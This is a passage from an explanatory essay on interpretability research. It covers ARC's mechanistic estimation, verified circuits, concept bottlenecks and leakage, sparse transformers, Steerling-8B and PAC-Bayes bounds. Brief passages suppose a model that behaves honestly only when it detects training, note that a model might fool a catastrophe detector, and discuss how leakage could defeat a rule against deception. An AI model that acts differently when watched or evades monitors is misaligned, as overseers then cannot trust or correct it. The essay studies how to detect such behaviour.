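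If the leftovers can be as large as 2 in either direction, 40 might beat 41, because 3 − 4 is negative. A proof that relies only on this limit must therefore count as errors all inputs whose two largest distinct numbers are consecutive. These make up 6.1 per cent of inputs, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 93.9 per cent. Checking each of the 63 consecutive pairs separately might cover the remaining inputs, but it would make the proof longer.

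Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off in their transformers, where shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds. More faithful explanations gave stronger bounds. Their main obstacle was that an explanation covers only the part of each grid of parameters that has a recognisable pattern. A transformer multiplies several of these grids together, and a short proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the most damaging way at every stage, so the worst-case errors compound.

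This can be very pessimistic. If a hundred leftovers of +1 or −1 add up, a proof that doesn't check their signs must allow for a total of 100. But if the signs are unrelated, the total will usually be within about 20 of zero.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A more modest aim is to prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with a complete image network and try removing one component at a time by replacing its activations with zeros. After each removal, they join the original network and the reduced copy into one larger network that feeds both the same image. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image close to a given one. If the proof succeeds, they leave the component out.

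They compared this with the usual method, which checks outputs only on sample images. On four image-recognition tasks, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance for all nearby images. All of the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. For one set of small photographs, the proved circuits averaged 19 components instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

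If two components cancel each other out, like the parts of the taxi-fare model that add and subtract €5, a search that removes one component at a time will keep both, so the circuit it finds can be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues prove that under some conditions this can't happen.

The networks are small, of the kind used in the verification competition, and the input-robust circuits average between 7 and 30 components. The method can't handle larger networks than the verifier can. Its proofs are also local, and show that the circuit agrees with the network, not that either gives the right answer.

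### One step of a calculated estimate

ARC avoids the pessimism of proofs by treating whatever has no known pattern as if it were random. It would estimate the sum of the hundred leftovers as zero, give or take 10. Christiano and two colleagues called this rule the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. It means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related, and then revising the estimate.

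The drone that steers against sideways drift shows how this works in a network. One unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the steering effort is their sum. Suppose now that the drift *x* is a standard normal variable, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first unit gives zero for the negative half of the drifts, so its average output is

∫₀^∞ *x* × e^(−*x*²/2)/√(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

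The integral is easy because *x* × e^(−*x*²/2) is the slope of −e^(−*x*²/2), which rises from −1 to 0. The other unit has the same average by symmetry, so the average effort is 0.80, which we calculated without running the network on any drifts.

We can add an alarm that outputs ReLU(effort − 0.80), the amount by which the effort exceeds its average. To estimate the alarm's average, we also need the spread of the effort. Each unit has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.34. If the units were independent, the effort would have a variance of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Treating the effort as normally distributed, we would then estimate the alarm's average as 0.83 × 0.40 = 0.33.

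But the units are related, since one is always zero when the other is positive. Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is −0.16. It counts twice in the variance of the sum, which falls to 0.36, and the estimate improves:

| Method | Variance of effort | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Presume that the units are independent | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Include their covariance | 0.36 | 0.240 |
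| Exact answer | 0.36 | 0.241 |

The small remaining error arises because the units' values aren't really normally distributed. Means, variances and covariances are the first in a series of statistics called cumulants, and later ones describe lopsidedness and relationships among three or more units. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The computation required grows quickly with higher orders. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, but its table of covariances has 65,536 entries and its table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million.

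### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set random sampling as the standard for such estimates. If someone runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" algorithm, given a suitable explanation of the network, can always achieve an error at least as low in about the same time. The explanation's length must be at most a fixed multiple of the network's parameter count.

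ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the word to mean deducing the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm would correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs, until the explanation included a reason to expect the same output on others.

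The explanation could trivially succeed by stating the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. It also wants a second algorithm to build the explanation during training, updating it as the parameters change. ARC would consider this worthwhile even if it doubled the cost of training.

Such an explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network itself. ARC wants an algorithm to be able to use it, whether or not a person can understand it. This would be a way of "knowing why the system works", as the sceptic's first premise requires, even though no person would understand the explanation.

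The conjecture remains unproved, and a stronger version is false. ARC had hoped that a mechanistic algorithm could always beat sampling by at least a small, growing factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this with a counterexample. It leaves open whether mechanistic algorithms can always match sampling. Hilton and colleagues have achieved the speed-up for several problems, including estimating the fraction of solutions to a random logic puzzle.

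### From an estimate to a guarantee

ARC aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that may never occur in testing. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC hopes to detect structure as it forms during training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

In the Alignment Research Center's simplest example, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling inputs until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

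As with the FAA's aircraft parts, a shared cause would invalidate this calculation. If one unusual phrase triggers all three conditions and appears in one input in 10 million, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. A good explanation would include the phrase. An estimate based on a poor explanation could be wrong by any amount, because the presumption of independence is a starting point for revision and doesn't limit the error.

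A proof of the principle for a particular training method would provide a limited guarantee, because it would bound only the average squared error over random training runs and questions. The squared error could then be more than a hundred times that bound in at most one case in a hundred.

Even an algorithm that matches sampling might not be useful for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a model fails on one input in 100 million, and there is time for a million samples. Sampling has an expected squared error of 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴. An algorithm that always answers "zero" has a squared error of (10⁻⁸)² = 10⁻¹⁶, which is a hundred times smaller, even though it misses the failure completely. ARC expects that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. This is a further hope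 that the principle doesn't imply.

The estimate would also depend on the detector and on the assumed mixture of inputs. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector might fool it. ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to check that the explanation is true, so a regulator who received a network and its explanation from a company would have to trust the company. A developer who recorded the whole training run might reasonably trust the resulting explanation.

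### Untrained networks

The best results so far are for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, studies networks of weighted sums and ReLUs with randomly chosen parameters. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, cumulant propagation was more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation, over a wide range of amounts. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

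ARC's method did even better on rare events. A million samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than one in a million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities as low as one in a hundred million to within 30 per cent. So, at least for these networks, a mechanistic method can do more than the matching sampling principle alone guarantees.

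In practice the method often takes longer than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware. A more serious limitation is that it relies on random parameters. It starts from the assumption that activations are roughly normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest departures from that. Training can make particular complicated relationships among many units important, and someone would have to specify which ones the method should track. ARC compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the second step, updating the explanation after each step of training, to be much harder.

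ARC has made some progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. In earlier experiments, which Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals also beat naive sampling. The team then turned to random networks to develop the theory.

### The estimation contest

Depth makes estimation difficult even in untrained networks, and ARC organised a public contest to improve on its methods. Entrants received the parameters of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, expected the best entries to use no sampling but allowed any method.

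The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The successful entries chose their inputs at least partly by design. Many paired each input with its negative or spread the inputs out in symmetrical patterns, so that errors partly cancelled. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's AI-assisted survey, describes an entry that greatly improved on earlier cumulant methods but still had about eight times the error of the best symmetrical pattern.

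A simple cumulant method did about as well as plain random sampling at the contest's width and depth. As depth increased, sampling overtook it before 24 layers in networks 64 units wide, but only at 48 layers or more in networks 1,024 units wide. The contest therefore doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns plain sampling and allows for better algorithms. It also measured averages, not the rare events that ARC most wants to estimate. But it shows that the advantage reported in the May paper can disappear quickly as networks get deeper.

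### A trained model with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC counts a model as explained only if the explanation leads to a good estimate of its accuracy.

For a list of two numbers, the model has 10 parameters, and ARC understands it fully. Where it matters most, the model multiplies each number by a factor and compares the results, and the two factors differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The model therefore goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, which happens in about 1 in 13,000 pairs (1 in 2π × 2,048). This is very close to the error rate in tests. Estimating the error rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

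ARC thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Researchers worked out what several of its 16 hidden units do. For example, after the model reads 3, 5 and 9, one unit holds about 5, the largest number before the latest one, and another holds about 4, which is how much the latest number raised the maximum. Using this idea, they built a model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, though it uses 22 hidden units.

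That still didn't explain the trained model. Most of its other units have dense connections that don't match anything in the handmade version, and the small errors in each description add up. ARC has no mechanistic estimate of this model's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says finding one would be a major breakthrough. Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has about 6 billion times as many parameters as this model.

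A defender of the method could fairly say that the researchers did much of this work by hand, whereas ARC ultimately wants an algorithm to do it. But the model is so small that trying such an algorithm on it would take little compute, and ARC has made this a public challenge.

### Christiano's two bets

After returning to lead ARC in 2026, Christiano divided the programme into two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising patterns. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the underlying idea the "no coincidence principle".

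The other bet is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than producing it. Mathematicians find and explain patterns by hand. Gradient descent automatically finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this "less than 50-50" odds.

The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. Mathematicians can choose problems that look manageable, but anyone who wants to certify a language model has to explain whatever training produced. Mathematicians also took centuries to explain some patterns that people noticed quickly, and a developer wouldn't have that long.

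Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano still thinks the attempt is worthwhile as a backup, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. An explanation of why a model is accurate in training could reveal, for example, that it gives true answers only when it detects signs that it is being trained. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

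## Can neural networks be built to be readable from the start?

ARC's researchers struggled to explain a model with 432 parameters because nothing in its training had favoured being easy to explain. Other researchers build inherently interpretable models, restricting a model's form before or during training so that people can read its workings directly. Data still determine what such a model contains, so it counts as a trained system. If the approach worked for powerful networks, the sceptic's second premise, that nobody knows why trained networks work, would be false for those networks.

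### Three rules and 130 factors

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for readable models. She objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then building a simpler one to explain it. She wrote that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users don't know which cases those are.

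An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but misdescribe how the model reaches them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only information correlated with race, such as age.

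As an alternative, Rudin offers a model that predicts an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
3. anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If the staff who enter those facts get 1 per cent of them wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

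Nobody wrote the three rules by hand. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, for example, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to prove that no other list of rules scores better on the Florida data. Experts designed COMPAS, but outsiders can't read it because the company keeps it secret, so in this case the trained system is easier to read than the designed one.

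Anyone can prove facts about the three-rule model by reading it, such as that it never predicts an arrest for a person over 23 with three or fewer earlier offences. A reader can also see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and can argue that no court should use it.

Rudin's argument against explanations is weaker when the aim is a guarantee, since a proof about one property doesn't have to reproduce the rest of a network's behaviour.

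The evidence on how accurate readable models are comes mostly from structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. In Rudin's work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model, and considered a rule banning opaque models wherever a readable one performs as well.

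Readable rules can use columns such as "earlier offences" because someone has already summarised a person's history in them. A photograph is only pixels, and no short list of rules about individual pixels will identify a tumour. Language is similar because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes handwriting recognition and sorting online images as low-stakes tasks, for which the field originally developed its methods.

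Reading X-rays is a visual task with high stakes. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some X-ray images and described the equipment, not the patient's illness. A readable model would have exposed its use of the word, but someone would first have to build one that interprets X-rays well.

### Concept bottlenecks

One way to make an image model readable is to have it base its answers on concepts that people understand. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, describes networks with two stages. The first stage scores the image on a list of concepts that people have chosen and named. The second predicts the answer from those scores alone. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the tasks in the paper, and they became more accurate when people corrected wrong concept scores.

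*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the example of a skin lesion, where a concept might be "has streaks" and the answer is whether the patient has melanoma. Suppose a model also scores whether the lesion has an irregular border, and its second stage calculates

2 × streaks + border − 1.5,

predicting melanoma if the result is positive. For one photograph the first stage gives streaks a score of 0.1 and the border 0.9, so the result is −0.4 and the model predicts a harmless lesion. A dermatologist who notices faint streaks can change 0.1 to 1. The result rises to 1.4, and the model predicts melanoma.

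The dermatologist can follow every step of the second stage, but the first stage is still an ordinary network, and she cannot tell from the model why that stage missed the streaks.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has only the streaks concept and gives these scores to 100 lesions:

| Lesion | Number of lesions | Streaks score |
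|---|---|---|
| Streaks, melanoma | 40 | 0.9 |
| Streaks, harmless | 10 | 0.8 |
| No streaks, melanoma | 10 | 0.2 |
| No streaks, harmless | 40 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model seems to detect streaks perfectly. Someone who knew only which lesions had streaks could diagnose at most 80 of the 100 correctly. But if the second stage learns to distinguish 0.9 from 0.8 and 0.2 from 0.1, it will get all 100 right, because the first stage has encoded other signs of melanoma in the exact scores.

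*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus accuracy, which is 20 percentage points here. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses information theory instead. For each concept it calculates

max(0, I(*ĉ*; *y*)/H(*y*) − I(*c*; *y*)/H(*y*)),

where H(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, I(*ĉ*; *y*) is how much of it the model's score removes, and I(*c*; *y*) is how much the true concept removes. In the example, half the lesions are melanomas, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The scores remove all of it, whereas knowing about the streaks removes only 0.28 bits, so the leakage is 0.72.

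Leakage can make human corrections harmful. If a dermatologist replaces every score in the table with a true 1 or 0, the information in the decimals is lost and accuracy falls from 100 to at most 80 per cent. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance. One test for leakage is to keep only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and see whether the model can still do the task.

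Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage would prevent the leakage in the table, although *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc fix. Rounding would also bring the model back down to 80 per cent. To avoid such losses, some newer models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested a model of this kind on photographs of birds. Simple classifiers were 5 percentage points more accurate at identifying the bird from the lists than from the visible concept scores, and 16 points more accurate in a harder version of the test.

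### One parameter in a thousand

Each neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks simpler by removing most of these connections. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer parameters until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero.

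The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each one. To test a circuit, they fixed the activations of everything outside it at their average values. At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

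One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. When the text is ready to close, an attention head in a later layer looks back for the place where the first neuron responded.
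3. The head copies the second neuron's number from that place.
4. A positive number makes the model write a double mark, and a negative number makes it write a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The other 32 are not used for this task and may matter for others.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1, and a list inside another list averages 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit will treat it as a simple list.

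From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unlike the Comet's engineers, the researchers could use the mechanism to predict which difference from their test cases would cause errors.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full network performs it. A 2026 replication, using models trained on simple English stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits that look readable. It then applied the same kind of search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this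 rule. The circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" had about 10 nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit could get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The second rule fails when both names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, so it must have been using the first name. But the search used only sentences with one man and one woman, and it often found a circuit that followed the second rule. Anyone who trusted that circuit would have wrongly expected the model to fail when both names had the same gender.

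These results count against the method of finding circuits, not against sparse training. The replication also set removed activations to zero, whereas OpenAI used averages, and this may have made the replication's circuits less faithful. OpenAI's prediction about long lists is better evidence, because it came true in the complete model. But Gao and colleagues concede that their test of faithfulness is imperfect. They also fully worked through only three tasks, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

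In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied parameters without choosing tasks. They set one non-zero parameter at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. An AI model then wrote short rules for where the parameter matters. A rule passed if restoring the parameter only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25 per cent. For instance, one parameter in OpenAI's model mattered almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from".

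On fresh text, rules held up reliably for 15 per cent of the non-zero parameters sampled from OpenAI's model and 9.6 per cent of those from a sparse story model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent for two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes individual parameters much easier to describe, but most still have no reliable description. Some rules may have failed because they could refer only to nearby words and not to their meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule shows when a parameter matters, not what it computes.

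### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied the concept bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the evidence about the model comes from the company itself. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The link to training data comes from a search for similar passages, and the company doesn't claim that those passages caused the output.

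Steerling fills in hidden words in blocks of text. For each word, an ordinary transformer produces a list of activations, which the model splits into three parts just before the output layer:

activations = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

Guide Labs fixed the labels for about 33,000 known concepts before training. The model learned roughly 100,000 more without preset labels. The remainder is whatever neither group captures.

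The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible word splits the same way. Suppose the word "diversify" gets a score of 5, made up of 2 from "investing", 1 from "risk", 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Deleting the contribution of "investing" at this point lowers the score by exactly 2. Rudin's complaint that explanations only approximate a model doesn't apply to this sum, because the model uses the sum to choose its words.

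Concept bottlenecks need labelled training data, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes as costly even for images. Guide Labs used AI models to do the labelling, according to its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. One model wrote descriptive tags for 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a second model labelled the training text. Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens in all, with penalties for missing the labels and for discovered concepts that duplicated known ones. For much of the training, the developers also randomly replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels, partly to limit leakage.

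People checked a sample of 100 concepts by reading the words most typical of each. They recognised an idea in 55 per cent of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison, they rated the AI's labels 3.98 out of 5 on average and labels written by other people 3.50. So the labels describe the text reasonably well, but this doesn't establish that Steerling uses each concept as its label suggests.

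### What the concepts explain

Guide Labs reports that concepts account, on average, for about 88 per cent of the contributions to Steerling's word scores. This figure includes both known concepts and discovered ones, which have no labels in advance. Removing the part that doesn't come from concepts made little difference on several benchmarks, but training without it reduced the model's performance enough that the developers kept it.

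The sum also covers only the last step. The concept module contains about 4 per cent of the parameters, and most of the rest are in the transformer that determines which concepts are active. Steerling's sum can show that "investing" raised the score of "diversify", but not why the transformer activated "investing" or whether the advice is sincere. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model. It also gives an example of leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" contains hidden information about gender.

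A LessWrong forum post about *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where changing a concept's contribution changes the word scores by a known amount, but it is a reasonable worry about all the earlier steps. The transformer could reach a decision in some other way and then activate whatever concepts produce the right words.

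Guide Labs' own tests give some support to this worry. After the main training run, the engineers tried to make the model write about a concept by adding that concept's direction to the activations inside the transformer. Some less common concepts never became active, however strongly the engineers added their directions. The engineers then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, and its combined score for following the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before this extra training, the model had scored 1.16 when the concept was just named in the prompt.

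The company also claims that models trained this way become easier to understand as they grow. It measured how well models of different sizes detect concepts, keep known and discovered concepts separate, route their predictions through concepts, and associate each concept with appropriate words. All four measures improved with more training computation. The fitted trends explain between 50 and 73 per cent of the variation between models. For Steerling, the predicted share of contributions coming from concepts was 92 per cent, slightly more than the actual 88.

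All four measures concern the concept module, though, which may improve while the unreadable rest of the network grows much faster. With a fixed list of concepts, the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89 per cent in a model built around a 10-million-parameter network to 4 per cent in Steerling and, by the company's estimate, under 1 per cent at the size of the largest models.

### The cost of readability

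Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The team had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro is roughly 100,000 times larger than that. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

The team therefore suggests using sparse models to study dense ones. In early experiments, it trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to write the other type. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to study a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception, in this way.

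Steerling's concept module costs much less. Guide Labs compares the model with others of about the same size, using figures from their developers' reports:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), % | School mathematics (GSM8K), % | Average of seven tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
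| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company points out that the others used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. Still, all of them are weak by late-2026 standards. Steerling gets fewer than half of a set of school mathematics problems right, while the strongest models find flaws in ciphers that experts had missed. This gap doesn't show how much readability reduces a model's ability, because Steerling is also far smaller than the strongest models and was trained on far less.

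It is fairer to compare the same network with and without the concept module. Guide Labs trained such pairs and found that the module made only a small difference to how quickly performance improves with computation. But the largest of these models used about 1/250 of the computation used to train Steerling, so any estimate of the module's effect on the performance of a model as capable as today's best is an extrapolation.

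### From readable parts to a guarantee

One obstacle to proving that a language model doesn't deceive is that nobody has labelled where the model represents a statement as false. Readable concepts could help with this. If a bottleneck included the concept "this statement is false", developers could specify that the model must never assert something while that concept is active, and a verifier or a simple filter could enforce the rule.

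The rule would prevent deception only if the concept were active whenever the model treated a statement as false. Leakage could defeat the rule, because the same information might pass through the remainder or through another concept's score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage from leaking the answer itself. It could happen even if the concept had a high average accuracy and the sum were arithmetically exact. Steerling's concepts are also mostly topics, such as investing, and knowing the topic does little to show whether the model is being honest.

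Accurate descriptions of a network's parts would still have to be combined into an accurate description of the whole. If an answer depends on 1,000 parts, and each part's description is right 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them will be right only about 37 per cent of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. Parts that work exactly as described can also produce errors when combined. In OpenAI's bracket circuit, one part detects opening brackets, another averages and a third applies a threshold. The circuit makes mistakes on long lists because it uses an average to measure nesting depth. Researchers could see this because the circuit is tiny, but they would need a systematic way to calculate the combined effect of billions of parts.

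Rudin's three-rule model avoids these problems because it is short enough to read in full and its predictions depend only on those rules. Banning opaque models wherever a readable one performs equally well could therefore work for predicting arrests. Such a ban would not affect the most capable language models, since no readable model comes close to matching them.

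## Can the training process itself be made predictable?

Other researchers study the training procedure instead of the finished network. If they could prove that a procedure reliably produces networks with a stated property, nobody would need to inspect the networks for it. Learning theorists have already proved results of this kind for one property, the average error on new examples.

### A bound from a short description

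A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a low training error alone guarantees nothing about new examples. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the network can do on those. In the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give for any error measured from 0 to 1, it is true with probability at least 1 − δ that

true error ≤ training error + √[(*L* × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

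The true error is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training examples, and *n* is the number of training examples. *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the network in a code chosen before anyone saw the data, and δ is the accepted risk that the training examples were unrepresentative enough to make the bound false.

If someone picks one network in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). But training uses the data to pick the network, so it may pick one whose training error is low by chance. At most 2ᴸ networks have a description of *L* bits, so the chance that any of them has a true error more than ε above its training error is at most 2ᴸ × e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. A suitable code extends the argument to descriptions of every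 length at once.

Theorists call this a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a preference among networks chosen before training, in this case a preference for networks with short descriptions.

Suppose a company adjusts an existing language model to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. The company had the original model before it saw the data, so the code can take that model for granted and describe only the adjustment. With a training error of 16 per cent and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

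| Bits in the adjustment | Training examples | Guaranteed error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300,000 | 17% |
| 80 | 800 | 35% |
| 2 million | 300,000 | 168% |

The last guarantee is worthless, since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

These figures are close to real ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) shows how to fit the adjustment of an 8-billion-parameter judge into about 80 bits, as 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale. With about 300,000 labelled answers, the best guarantee was an error of at most 16.9 per cent, and the judge got 16.2 per cent of fresh answers wrong. With only 792 examples, the best guarantee was an error of at most 36 per cent. Ordinary adjustments on the larger set took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. They made fewer mistakes, about 14 per cent, but their guarantees were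 worthless.

Like the ACAS Xu proofs, this counts against the sceptic's first premise, but it isn't stronger than testing. With 300,000 fresh examples, the company could drop *L* from the formula and get within about 0.2 percentage points of the true error. Lamb and colleagues offer their method mainly for cases where labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

### From ungrammatical text to working models

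A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that a model with GPT-2's architecture would get at most 96.41 per cent of next words wrong, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. To keep the model's description short, they had to restrict its training so severely that it often wrote ungrammatical text.

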